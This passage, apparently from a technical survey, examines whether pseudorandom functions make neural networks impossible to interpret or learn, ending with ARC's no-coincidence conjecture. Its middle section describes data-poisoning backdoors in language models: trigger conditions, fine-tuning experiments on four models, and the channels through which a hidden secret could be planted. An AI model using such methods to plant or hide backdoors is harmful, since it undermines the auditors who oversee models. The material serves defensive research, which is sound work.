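If the unknown function is $F_s$, the distinguisher answers "yes" with probability $\frac12+\gamma$. If the function is truly random, its value at $x$ is a coin flip independent of everything $L$ has seen, so the distinguisher answers "yes" with probability exactly $\frac12$. The advantage is therefore $\gamma$. Bogdanov and Rosen let $x$ be any random input, so $L$ may already have asked about it. This happens with probability at most $q/2^k$, so the advantage is still at least $\gamma-q/2^k$. With 128-bit inputs and $2^{40}$ questions, the correction is at most $2^{-88}$.

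So no efficient $L$ can have a non-negligible $\gamma$ if $F_s$ is pseudorandom. The same limit applies to explanations. Suppose one algorithm queries the network and writes an explanation, and a second algorithm uses it to predict outputs on fresh inputs. Together they form an $L$. The explanation may be a decision tree, a list of influential inputs or a page of prose, of any length an efficient algorithm can write. If the second algorithm correctly predicts 51% of fresh outputs for typical keys, the pair breaks the pseudorandom function with advantage 0.01.

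The same problem affects scores other than predictive accuracy. Any efficiently computable score for explanations produced by querying the function has nearly the same distribution on $F_s$ as on a truly random function. A high score on $F_s$ is therefore not evidence that an explanation has found structure, because explanations of a function with no structure would score as high about as often.

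The result applies only to the pseudorandom part of a network's behaviour. If a loan classifier's decisions are sensible but the last digit of its confidence score is set with $F_s$, an explanation can predict the decisions perfectly and fail only on that digit. The result also holds only on average over random keys and inputs, so the output on a particular input may still be easy to predict.

### What the key gives away

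A truly random function on 128-bit inputs almost certainly has no description much shorter than its table of $2^{128}$ values, whereas the code for $F$ and the key $s$ fully describe $F_s$. An observer with unlimited time could find the key by testing every candidate against the network's recorded answers. If functions with different keys behave like unrelated random functions, a wrong key agrees with 200 one-bit answers with probability $2^{-200}$, so the expected number of wrong 128-bit keys that survive is about $2^{-72}$. Two hundred answers are therefore almost certainly enough to identify the key, but no known method finds it much faster than trying every key. Pseudorandomness thus makes the network's short description infeasible to find from its behaviour.

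The key makes the network's function easy to compute, but an auditor may also want to work backwards, for example to find inputs that produce a dangerous output. For the tree construction, Bogdanov and Rosen report that with a suitable generator, anyone who holds the key can efficiently find an input that maps to all zeros. They also report that for certain parameter settings, recovering $x$ from $F_s(x)$ is infeasible for a noticeable fraction of inputs, even with the key. So a short description of a function does not guarantee a short argument for each of its properties. The no-coincidence conjecture addresses this gap (see "Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation").

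### Reading the weights

An inspector who has the weights can predict the network's outputs perfectly by running it, so accurate predictions alone don't show understanding. An explanation has to provide something more, such as a shorter description of the network.

If the builder stores the key plainly, an inspector who knows the network's design can easily read it from the weights. In a direct implementation of Naor and Reingold's function, for example, the secrets $a_0,\dots,a_k$ appear there as constants. An inspector who doesn't know the design has to reverse-engineer the arithmetic first, which may be laborious, but the function's pseudorandomness doesn't prevent it.

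A builder can easily hide the key of the tree construction. Starting from a 128-bit key, the builder computes the 1,024 node values ten levels below the root, stores them in the network and deletes the key. The network still computes the same function, because the first ten input bits select a stored value and the other bits continue down the tree from there. The stored values occupy 131,072 bits, 1,024 times the length of the key that generated them. By the level-by-level argument, no efficient test distinguishes them from 1,024 independent random strings. An inspector who knows the design and can read every weight therefore can neither find the shorter description nor tell that it exists.

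This trick hides only the common origin of the stored values. The inspector still sees 1,024 working seeds and understands how the network uses them. A more ambitious aim is to scramble the whole network so that having its weights is no more useful than being able to query it. Bogdanov and Rosen note that for pseudorandom functions this is impossible in a strong sense. One difference is that the weights are a compact program for the function, which no efficient observer can produce from queries. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a weaker guarantee, but it is enough for some backdoor constructions (see "Backdoors locked with a secret key").

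### Automatic tests for structure

An auditor without the weights could also fix most of the input bits, record the output for every setting of the remaining ones, and run an automatic test for structure on the complete table. Razborov and Rudich studied tests like this to understand why complexity theorists had made so little progress in proving that particular functions need large circuits, which is one route to separating P from NP.

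A typical proof of this kind relies on a property that hard functions have and easy ones lack. Razborov and Rudich called a proof *natural* if its property meets three conditions, which *Natural Proofs Versus Derandomization* (2012) summarises:

- It is constructive, meaning that an efficient algorithm can check it from the function's table.
- It is large, so a large fraction of all functions have it.
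- It is useful, so no function with a small circuit has it.

"Efficient" here means polynomial in the length of the table, which is $2^k$ for $k$ input bits.

Suppose such a property exists, and suppose that small circuits can compute a pseudorandom function that resists attacks of up to $2^{n^\alpha}$ steps, for an $n$-bit key and some $\alpha>0$. Fix all but $k$ input bits, with $k$ a small enough power of $n$ that recording the function's table and checking the property takes fewer than $2^{n^\alpha}$ steps. No $F_s$ has the property, since each has a small circuit. If at least half of all functions have it, checking it distinguishes $F_s$ from a random function with advantage at least $\frac12$, which contradicts the assumption. This assumption is stronger than the earlier one, because the function must withstand attacks that run for far more than polynomial time. If the Diffie–Hellman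 problem is that hard, the obstacle applies even to constant-depth threshold networks.

The same argument applies to an automatic test that uses only a network's behaviour. Suppose the test reports structure in every small network and reports none in at least half of all random functions. Then "the test finds no structure" is a constructive, large and useful property, so the test can't exist. Over random keys $s$, any real test must report structure in $F_s$ about as often as in a random function, so a test with few false alarms will miss nearly all pseudorandom networks.

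Such tests do work on weaker circuits. Boppana's test picks a random input, flips one bit and checks whether the output changes. The output changes half the time for a random function, but rarely for a small, shallow circuit of AND and OR gates. A shallow threshold network, however, can compute parity (whether the number of 1s in the input is odd), which changes with every flip.

*Almost-natural proofs* (2008) shows that the obstacle is sensitive to the largeness condition. If that condition is weakened slightly, properties that meet the weakened condition and the other two provably exist. These properties may be useful in complexity theory, but they are little help to an auditor, because the corresponding test would report structure in nearly every function, including nearly every random one.

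Dropping usefulness is a more promising way around the theorem. An auditor's test only has to work on the networks people actually train, rather than on every small network, and the theorem does not cover that case. The argument also does not apply to tests that read the weights. Two networks that compute the same function can have very different weights, so such a test does not check a property of the function.

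### How much structure an observer can extract

By Shannon's measure, a generator's output contains only as much information as its seed. To an observer who can't recover the seed, it is a long string of noise. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose a measure that takes the observer's side. Let $X$ be a random string of $n$ bits, and consider programs $P$ that can both sample strings and compute their probabilities within a time limit $T$. Choose the program that minimises the total length of a two-part description:

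$$P^*=\arg\min_P\left\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\left[\log_2\tfrac{1}{P(X)}\right]\right\}.$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to write down the program, and the second is the expected number needed to encode the data using it. Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the *epiplexity*, $S_T(X)=|P^*|$, and the second term for that program the *time-bounded entropy*, $H_T(X)$. Epiplexity measures the structure that a model can use, and time-bounded entropy measures what looks random to it. Uniformly random bits have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, while a string that alternates between 0 and 1 has little of either.

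For a generator that stretches a random $k$-bit seed to $n$ bits, and against which polynomial-time tests have advantage at most $\varepsilon$, Finzi and colleagues prove that

$$H_{\mathrm{Poly}}>n-2-n\varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad S_{\mathrm{Poly}}\le c+n\varepsilon$$

for a constant $c$. If a 128-bit seed produces a million bits, their Shannon entropy is 128 bits, but their time-bounded entropy is almost a million and their epiplexity is close to constant.

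The entropy bound follows from another distinguishing test. A model can assign probability $2^{-(n-t)}$ or more to at most $2^{n-t}$ strings, so a random string is among them with probability at most $2^{-t}$. A string from the generator is among them with probability at most $2^{-t}+\varepsilon$, since otherwise checking whether the model assigns a string at least $2^{-(n-t)}$ would break the generator. Summing these probabilities over $t=0,1,\dots,n-1$ shows that the model saves fewer than $2+n\varepsilon$ bits on average. The uniform model needs only $n$ bits plus a constant, so a longer program can improve on it by almost nothing.

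By this measure, a pseudorandom network's answers are noise, with no deep structure for a better tool to find. But this holds only if the seed is random and unknown. For one fixed seed, the best program contains the seed, so its length is roughly 128 bits plus the code for the generator, and the remaining entropy is close to zero. The time limit applies to running the program, not to finding it. An auditor usually has one particular network, so low epiplexity over random seeds shows that its behaviour is infeasible to model from outside, but not that the network has no compact description.

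Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity by training a neural network on the data. The simplest estimate is the area between the loss curve and its final value, which approximates how much the model learned during training. The curve should stay flat on the output of a pseudorandom generator, but a network that is too small or badly tuned would also produce a flat curve.

The theory is much less informative about highly structured data. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, epiplexity can grow at least as fast as $\log n$, but the proof gives no explicit example. They concede that this is much slower than the power-law growth they see in some natural data.

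### Does a trained network resemble a hash function?

A common reply is that trained networks are not arbitrary circuits. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, is hard to interpret because its designers removed every regularity they could find. The physical world, by contrast, has trees, cars and other things that recur and behave similarly despite differing in detail. A network that learns to predict this world will probably reflect its regularities, which interpretability researchers hope to find.

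Conway's Game of Life is an intermediate case. A simple rule updates a grid of cells, and predicting one cell a million steps ahead seems to need a full simulation. Yet the grid also produces gliders and other stable patterns, and Finzi and colleagues point out that an observer with limited computation can learn these objects and how they interact. An algorithm called Hashlife uses repeated patterns in the grid to make the simulation far faster, while nobody has found a comparable shortcut for SHA-256.

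The history of ciphers gives the reply some support, since pseudorandomness is hard to achieve even on purpose. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, derives the keys for its 16 rounds from one master key. Bogdanov and Rosen suggest that this process may serve partly to make the cipher hard for humans to analyse. Matsui still found linear relations between its inputs and outputs that let an attacker learn it from $2^{43}$ queries, fewer than the $2^{56}$ possible keys. A network that nobody designed to resist analysis would probably contain more detectable structure than DES does.

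But this is only a presumption about typical networks. It doesn't rule out that someone has deliberately built a pseudorandom component into the weights. The section "What training on examples can put into a network" discusses whether ordinary training could produce one.

A function doesn't have to be as complicated as a hash to look random to an observer who can't choose the inputs. Blum, Furst, Kearns and Lipton proposed a function of $n$ bits that takes the majority of $\log_2 n$ secretly chosen bits and the parity of another $\log_2 n$, and outputs 1 if exactly one of the two results is 1. With 1,024 input bits, it depends on at most 20 of them. They conjectured that nobody can efficiently tell it from a random function by looking at random examples. The best known algorithms for learning it from such examples take more than polynomial time, so an auditor who has only a log of a network's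 past answers might never find the rule. An auditor who can query the network would find the relevant bits quickly by flipping each input bit on many inputs, and could then record the output for all $2^{20}$ combinations of the relevant bits, about a million.

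## What training on examples can put into a network

Someone who sets the weights by hand can make a small network compute a pseudorandom function. Training is more limited because it has to find the weights from examples, and for some functions it fails even though the network is large enough to compute them.

### Parity is easy to represent and hard to reach

The standard example is parity, where the label is $+1$ if a secret subset $S$ of the $d$ input bits contains an even number of 1s and $-1$ if it contains an odd number. Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, recall that a single hidden layer of $|S|+1$ ReLU units can compute this function exactly. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, and a weighted sum of these units can zigzag between $+1$ and $-1$ to match the label as the number of 1s in $S$ rises.

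Parity is also easy to learn with Gaussian elimination. Each random example gives a linear equation modulo 2 in the unknown members of $S$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to find the set.

Gradient descent has much more trouble, for reasons that Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, made precise. Let $p_w$ be the network's output and $h$ the target. With squared loss, the gradient is

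$$\mathbb{E}\big[(p_w(x)-h(x))\,\nabla p_w(x)\big].$$

The target matters only through $\mathbb{E}[h(x)\nabla p_w(x)]$, which is its correlation with a function that doesn't depend on $h$. Any two different parities have zero correlation with each other, so no single function can correlate much with many of them. Its squared correlations with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most its own mean square. If that mean square is at most $G^2$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target has an average square of at most

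$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}.$$

For any other class $\mathcal{H}$ of uncorrelated functions, the bound is $G^2/|\mathcal{H}|$. For parities with $d=100$, the part of the gradient that depends on the target parity typically has size $2^{-50}G$, or about $10^{-15}G$, which is far below the precision of 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is practically the same whichever parity produced the labels, and a larger network or a different architecture doesn't help.

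Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues used a hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, enough to represent every parity. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around $d=30$ training did not raise accuracy above chance in any reasonable time.

This argument averages over random sets $S$, so it doesn't cover one particular parity, such as the parity of all $d$ bits. Shoshani and Shamir prove that gradient descent also fails on any fixed parity of sufficient size. Their theorem applies to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and Gaussian initial weights, trained with a linear loss and some Gaussian noise in every step. Unless the width or the number of steps is exponential in $|S|$, the correlation between network and target almost surely stays below $e^{-|S|/18}$. But the constants are far too loose to explain the failure at 30 bits. With 1,000 hidden units, a million steps and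 noise of standard deviation 1, the theorem starts to apply at over 2,100 bits.

Some changes to the training procedure get around the obstacle. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network $k$ images, each with a line that sloped up or down, and asked for the parity of the slopes. When $k was large, networks trained only on the final answer made no progress, even after 20,000 steps. Networks that also received the correct slope for each image learned much faster, in only 2,500 steps. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent with small enough batches can learn any parity in polynomial time from a carefully constructed initialisation that doesn't depend on the target. Shoshani and Shamir explain that this construction makes the network carry out a conventional algorithm, such as Gaussian elimination, while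 it trains. Parity is therefore an obstacle to the usual training from ordinary random weights, but not to every form of gradient descent.

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) extends the negative result from parities to networks. ReLU networks whose width is proportional to the input length can compute every parity, so full-batch gradient descent can't learn all such networks in polynomially many steps, though it may still learn most of them.

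### Networks that no efficient algorithm can learn

If the target is a pseudorandom function instead of parity, Gaussian elimination and every other efficient method also fail, because a successful predictor would break the function. Learning theorists call such results *representation-independent* because they hold whatever form the predictions take. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) lists pseudorandomness as one of three main ways to prove them, alongside public-key cryptography and average-case assumptions from complexity theory.

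Even very shallow networks can be hard to learn in this sense. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of intersections of half-spaces, which threshold networks of depth two can compute. Learning them is hard if approximating short vectors in high-dimensional lattices is hard.

*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) shows that learning remains hard even with smooth, Gaussian inputs instead of strings of bits. The result relies on the *learning with rounding* (LWR) assumption, a relative of learning with errors. A secret vector $w$ of integers modulo $q$ defines a function that computes $\langle w,x\rangle \bmod q$ and rounds the result to a coarser scale. The assumption is that for random $x$ these rounded values look random to anyone who doesn't have $w$.

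To get from a hard function $f$ on bits to a network on Gaussian numbers, Chen and colleagues refine a technique by Daniely and Vardi. The signs of a Gaussian vector $z$ are random bits, so the network can extract the signs and then apply $f$. But a ReLU network is continuous and can only approximate the sign function, and the approximation fails when a coordinate is close to zero. The technique therefore subtracts a penalty that is large for such inputs:

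$$f^*(z)=\mathrm{ReLU}\big(f(\widetilde{\mathrm{sign}}(z))-\mathrm{bad}(z)\big).$$

The output is zero wherever the approximation fails. Anyone who has an example $(x,f(x))$ can turn it into a Gaussian example for $f^*$ without knowing $f$, by drawing random magnitudes, giving them the signs determined by $x$, and computing the label from $f(x)$ and the penalty. A learner for $f^*$ would therefore also learn $f$. Daniely and Vardi's version adds two hidden layers to the network for $f$, and Chen and colleagues' version adds one.

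*On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) later added a result for shallower networks whose labels contain a little Gaussian noise. The main results are:

| Hidden layers | What the learner receives | Learners that fail | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Gaussian inputs, slightly noisy labels | All polynomial-time learners | A continuous version of learning with errors |
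| One | Random bits, exact labels | All polynomial-time learners | LWR |
| Two | Gaussian inputs, exact labels | Statistical-query learners | None |
| Two | Gaussian inputs, exact labels | All polynomial-time learners | LWR, against slightly more than polynomial time |
| A larger constant | Exact labels for any inputs it chooses | All polynomial-time learners | Diffie–Hellman or learning with errors |

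A *statistical-query* learner receives only approximate averages over the data, as noisy gradient descent does. The last row covers the most powerful access. Depth matters there, since an efficient algorithm cited by Chen and colleagues learns any network with one hidden layer from the queries in that row.

These results all concern the worst case among networks of a given size, and their proofs build the hard networks around a parity or a cryptographic secret. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore warns against concluding that practical networks can't be learned. However, a network may be hard to learn even without a deliberately planted secret. Chen and colleagues also cite lower bounds for networks with random weights whose depth grows faster than the logarithm of the input length, though these bounds apply only to a restricted type of statistical-query learner.

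### Weak generators that networks learn to predict

Networks can be trained to predict many generators that pass for random in everyday use. Hassan (2021), in *Cracking Random Number Generators using Machine Learning*, trained a network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units on about two million outputs of xorshift128, a fast non-cryptographic generator of 32-bit numbers. Given four consecutive outputs, the network predicted every bit of the next one correctly, on 10,000 test numbers and on 100,000 numbers from a new seed.

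This task consists of 32 small parity problems. The generator's last four outputs make up its whole state, and each bit of the next number is the XOR of three to six bits from the first and fourth of those outputs. There are about 10.7 million parities of four bits out of 128, compared with $2^{128}$ parities of any size, so the bound $G^2/|\mathcal{H}|$ does not rule out a usable gradient.

Hassan could read the rule from the trained weights. The second and third numbers had no strong connections to the hidden layer. Output bit 0 depended on five hidden units, which responded to exactly the four input bits in the generator's formula for that bit. Output bit 11 had the least clear connections, and it is one of only two bits that combine six inputs. The network did not learn a secret, since the rule is the same for every seed and anyone who knows it can make the same predictions by hand.

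In *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) gave transformers, the architecture behind current language models, the harder task of predicting sequences from linear congruential generators, $x\to ax+c \bmod m$. The test sequences used values of $a$ and $c$ that never occurred in training, so the model had to infer the rule from the earlier numbers in each sequence. With a fixed modulus, it succeeded up to $m=2^{32}$, and the amount of the sequence it needed to see grew only as about $m^{1/4}$.

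The generator $x\to 5x+3 \bmod 16$ from the first section shows the regularity that the model found. Every number in its sequence (1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, ...) equals the one four places earlier plus 4, modulo 16, so the last two bits repeat every four steps. For any full-period generator whose modulus is a power of two, jumping back $2^k$ steps at a time leaves the lowest $k$ bits unchanged and shortens the cycles of the higher bits.

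A transformer with one layer and one attention head (the component that selects which earlier numbers to use) learned this for $m=2048$. Its accuracy jumped at positions 2, 4, 8 and so on. It attended most strongly to the number $2^k$ steps back, for the largest $k$ that the sequence so far allowed. When Tao and colleagues removed everything except this strongest link, the model still copied the lowest $k$ bits but could no longer predict the higher ones.

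When the modulus was also new, the model needed at least three layers, and it generalised to moduli up to $2^{16}$. One attention head tracked the largest number so far as an estimate of the modulus. On a sequence with modulus 2048, Tao and colleagues replaced this head's output with its output from a sequence with modulus 1024. The model then often predicted numbers below 1024. They could not work out in detail how the model computes the higher digits when the modulus is new.

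Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, studied permuted congruential generators (PCGs), the family that NumPy uses by default. These generators scramble their state with shifts, XORs and rotations and output only part of the result. Transformers predicted them with over 90% accuracy for moduli $m$ up to $2^{22}$, after seeing about $\frac12\sqrt m$ numbers. Training from scratch stalled for moduli of $2^{20}$ and above. At $m=2^{20}$, accuracy on the 640th number was 4% after 75,000 steps. Starting from a model that had already learned a smaller modulus removed the stall. The learned embeddings grouped numbers by their runs of zeros, a property that rotation preserves, but Tao and Barkeshli do not fully explain the algorithm the transformers learned.

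NumPy's version has a 128-bit state, so if the trend continued, a transformer would need about $2^{63}$ outputs to predict it. But Tao and Barkeshli describe a conventional attack that recovers this generator's state from 64 outputs in at most 20,000 CPU hours, if the attacker knows the multiplier. A network's failure to predict a generator is therefore very weak evidence that the generator is secure.

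Congruential generators probably suit gradient descent because a partial solution already improves predictions. A model that has learned only the lowest bits predicts better than chance and can then build on them. With a large parity, a model does no better than chance until it has found the whole set of input bits that determine the answer.

### Installing a trigger condition means learning it

An attacker who works only through training data faces the same limits. In *poisoning*, the attacker adds training examples that pair inputs containing the trigger with the malicious response. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that poisoning can't install a trigger condition that is infeasible to learn from examples. The paper is a preprint from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check the proof or repeat the experiments.

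Let $V(x)=1$ if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise. (Kaneko calls $V$ the verifier.) A training procedure is *poisoning-based* if $V$ enters it only through labels:

- The only input that depends on $V$ is a sample $S$ of polynomially many pairs $(x_i,V(x_i))$.
- The inputs $x_i$ are independent draws from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$, and the attacker's success is also measured on $\mathcal{D}$.
- The architecture, initial weights, hyperparameters and random coins do not depend on $V$.

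The attacker may run the training and choose $\mathcal{D}$ with $V$ in mind. The definition also covers data that anyone could efficiently compute from such a sample, including the preference pairs that developers use to tune chatbots.

Let $B(M,x)$ be an efficient check of whether model $M$ gives the malicious response to $x$. The attacker succeeds with error rates $\varepsilon_1$ and $\varepsilon_0$ if the model misses at most a fraction $\varepsilon_1$ of triggers and fires on at most a fraction $\varepsilon_0$ of other inputs. Kaneko's lemma is that the function

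$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

is then an efficient learner for $V$, whose error on $\mathcal{D}$ is at most

$$\varepsilon_1\Pr[V(x)=1]+\varepsilon_0\Pr[V(x)=0]\le\max(\varepsilon_0,\varepsilon_1).$$

Training and the check both run in polynomial time, and $h_S$ depends on $V$ only through the labelled sample, so together they form an ordinary learning algorithm with output $h_S$. On a trigger, $h_S$ errs exactly when the backdoor fails to fire, and on any other input it errs exactly when the backdoor fires by mistake. Weighting the two error rates by how often each kind of input occurs gives the bound. Both rates are necessary, because a model that always gives the malicious response never misses a trigger but has learned nothing about $V$.

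A dichotomy follows. If poisoning can install $V$, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and obtain an equally accurate copy of $V$. If no efficient algorithm can learn $V$, as with a pseudorandom function under a random key, no efficient poisoning procedure can install it. (Hardness here has to refer to a random $V$ from a family, since some algorithm always outputs any single fixed $V$.)

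Giving the model a secret key does not help the attacker either. If the key is in the prompt, a defender with full access to the model and its inputs can read it. If the key is in the weights, it must have got there through the labels, so the lemma applies.

This adds little mathematically to the earlier argument that a successful predictor breaks a pseudorandom function. But the definition is useful because it shows that anyone planting a backdoor with cryptographic secrecy must put the secret into the model by some route other than the labels.

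### Experiments on four language models

Kaneko tested the dichotomy by fine-tuning four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The malicious response was always one fixed string. The defender fine-tuned the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of labelled examples.

In the main experiment, the inputs were sequences of 16 integers between 0 and 1023, and the trigger condition was

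$$V_w(x)=1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \langle w,x\rangle \bmod 1024\ge 512.$$

The attacker kept $w$ secret in both of its versions. In one, $w$ selects a single secret position, so the input is a trigger if the number there is at least 512. In the other, all 16 entries of $w$ are random, which makes recovering $w$ an LWR problem. Half of all inputs are triggers in either case. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, averaged over three seeds, the results on new inputs were:

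| Key | Model | Fires on triggers | Fires on other inputs | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One position | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| One position | Llama-3-8B | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| One position | Mistral-7B | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| One position | Gemma-2-9B | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| LWR | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
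| LWR | Llama-3-8B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LWR | Mistral-7B | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| LWR | Gemma-2-9B | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The attacker's accuracy is the average of the success rates on triggers and on other inputs, so chance is 0.5. With the LWR key, the models correctly classified 82 to 87% of their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones, so they had memorised labels without learning the rule.

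With the single-position key, attacker and defender improved together as the number of triggers grew. For Qwen, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.51 and 0.48 with 10 triggers, 0.79 and 0.76 with 1,000, and 0.91 for both with 10,000. Fine-tuning needs far more examples than necessary to learn this rule. A wrong position holds a high number in all of ten triggers with probability $2^{-10}$, so a program that checks the 16 positions would find the right one from ten triggers at least about 98.5% of the time. A defender who guesses the form of the rule could therefore need far fewer examples than the attacker.

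The LWR result is weaker evidence than its name suggests because the cryptographic assumption concerns much longer keys. Kaneko says that with 16 entries, the relevant difficulty is the kind gradient-based learners face, as with parity. The attacker and defender both fail using the same method, so the experiment doesn't test whether a defender with a different algorithm could recover the key.

A second experiment used triggers that require all of $k$ secret strings to appear in the text, with $k$ from 1 to 10. For each side, Kaneko recorded the smallest sample size, on a grid from 30 to 10,000, at which error fell to 5%. The medians were equal or one grid step apart, a factor of about three, and the attacker never needed more examples than the defender. On three published attacks, the attacker's and defender's accuracies were 0.86 and 0.84 when the trigger was sentence structure, 0.79 and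 0.80 when it was writing style, and 0.90 and 0.88 when it was statistical word patterns.

### Where the theorem stops

The biggest assumption is that the defender has labelled triggers. If triggers are extremely rare among ordinary inputs, a defender may never see one, and having the weights doesn't automatically reveal any. Kaneko suggests defenders could get triggers from adversarial testing or investigations after an incident.

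He also tried to obtain examples with Piccolo, an existing method that searches a model for likely trigger strings. With up to two secret strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels, and with three to eight it needed about one grid step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach 5% error within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most failed. The search targeted the malicious response, which a real defender may not know.

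For a defender who does know the response, it is simpler to run the model and check for it. Reconstruction is more useful for blocking triggers before they reach the model, or when the output doesn't reveal the attack. For example, if a trigger only changes a loan decision from "no" to "yes", the answer alone doesn't show that anything malicious happened.

Kaneko's result also concerns reconstruction only. It doesn't show that a defender can detect whether a model has a backdoor, find a first trigger, or remove the behaviour. (Learnability can also help a defender recognise a trigger when someone uses it, as "Recognising a trigger when it is used" explains.)

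The requirement that training and evaluation share one distribution is easy to overlook. A learner can recover a hidden linear rule from labels on a few well-chosen inputs even when it can't from labels on random ones, and Tao and Barkeshli's models learned large generators only with help from smaller ones. An attacker who trains on special inputs might therefore install a condition that a defender can't learn from ordinary inputs. Intermediate steps in the poisoned responses could have a similar effect, like the slope labels in the image experiment. Kaneko's definition excludes both cases, and he knows of no poisoning attack that uses either to obtain cryptographic hardness.

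He lists six channels through which information about the trigger condition can reach a model:

| Channel | Does the theorem cover it? |
|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned examples | Yes, a defender can learn from the same kind of labels |
| A secret in the input when the model runs | Yes, the defender can read it |
| Training inputs optimised against the secret | No |
| Random coins of training | No (see "Backdoors hidden in random weights") |
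| Weights that the attacker writes directly | No (see "Backdoors locked with a secret key") |
| An outside service that the model consults | No, the theorem requires a self-contained model |

The random coins matter even without an attacker. Labels can't transfer the key of a pseudorandom function into a network, but the initial weights are random and usually unknown to an auditor. A trained network may keep some of this randomness. If it does, part of its behaviour could conceivably look random to some learners, given the lower bounds for deep random networks. Neither Kaneko's theorem nor the experiments on weak generators rule this out.

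## Whether every surprising behaviour has an explanation

Some of a trained network's behaviour may be an accident of the random bits used in training, with nothing more to explain. But a trained network also predicts its training data far better than a random network does, which is clearly not an accident. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which does theoretical research on AI safety, starts from the belief that every such surprising fact has an explanation. The explanation may be as long as the network itself and incomprehensible to people, provided an algorithm can use it.

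### Coincidences that need a reason

Nobody has proved that $\pi$ is a normal number, which means roughly that every digit appears in it equally often. Mathematicians believe it anyway, and Timothy Gowers explains why with the *no-coincidence principle*, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics always has a reason. If 11% of the digits of $\pi$ were 3s, there would have to be a reason, and nobody has seen any sign of one.

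An explanation can fall short of a proof. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* gives the example of prime numbers, which in a certain sense leave remainder 3 more often than remainder 1 when divided by 4. Mathematicians understand why this should happen, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Informal arguments of this kind often start from a *presumption of independence*, which treats quantities as independent until someone points out a connection. ARC's *Competing with sampling* applies it to the circuit $(x_1\wedge x_2)\wedge(x_2\wedge x_3)$, where $\wedge$ means AND and the input bits are random. Each bracket is 1 with probability 1/4, so the presumption gives 1/16 for the whole circuit. The true probability is 1/8, because the output is 1 exactly when all three bits are 1. Both brackets use $x_2$, and this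 connection explains the discrepancy.

### A conjecture about reversible circuits

ARC's formal version of the principle concerns *reversible circuits*, in which every gate maps different inputs to different outputs, so the whole circuit permutes the possible strings. Let $C$ be such a circuit on $3n$ bits, and let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

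For $n=5$ there are 15 bits, and $2^{10}=1{,}024$ inputs end in five zeros. If the circuit behaved like a random map, each of their outputs would end in five zeros with probability 1/32, so about 32 of them should do so. The probability that none does is about $e^{-32}$, or roughly $10^{-14}$. In general it is

$$(1-2^{-n})^{2^{2n}}\approx e^{-2^n}.$$

This probability has to be small enough that chance is unlikely to produce the property in any of the possible circuits. ARC suggests drawing random circuits with $n^2$ layers of $n$ gates, where each gate is one of the 40,320 reversible maps on three bits. At $n=5$, specifying such a circuit takes about 2,900 bits, so a property with probability $10^{-14}$ will occur by chance in many of the $2^{2900}$ possible descriptions. At $n=20$, the description takes about 231,000 bits, but the probability falls to about $2^{-1{,}500{,}000}$. At that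 size and above, chance should not produce even one circuit with the property.

Yet some circuits do have it. A circuit that flips every bit turns $n$ final zeros into $n$ ones, for instance. That circuit has an obvious structure, and ARC conjectures that every circuit with the property has some structure that one can point out. Formally, there is a polynomial-time algorithm $V$, the *verifier*, that reads a circuit and an *advice string* $\pi$ such that:

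- for every $C$ with the property, some $\pi$ of polynomial length makes $V$ accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

The advice string is the explanation. The 99% condition stops the verifier from accepting everything, but it doesn't require the advice to be a proof. Consider a circuit that leaves the first $n$ bits alone and thoroughly scrambles the other $2n$. Only $2^n$ different cases matter, each with a $2^{-n}$ chance of violating the property, so the property holds with probability about $1/e$, or 37%. Since the verifier must accept every circuit that has the property, "the first $n$ bits never change" should be enough advice. The verifier will then accept many circuits of this type that lack the property, which is allowed because such circuits are rare among random ones.

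The choice of property matters too. ARC first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but a verifier could check this property by testing a few random inputs, without any advice. In contrast, a violation of $P$ turns up only about once in $2^n$ tries, so random sampling is impractical. Ordinary random circuits were also unsuitable because many compute constant functions, so it would not be a coincidence if one always output 1.

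### What the conjecture borrows from complexity theory

NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that is quick to check, and coNP is the class for which every "no" has one. If the verifier had to reject every circuit without the property, instead of 99% of random circuits, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP.

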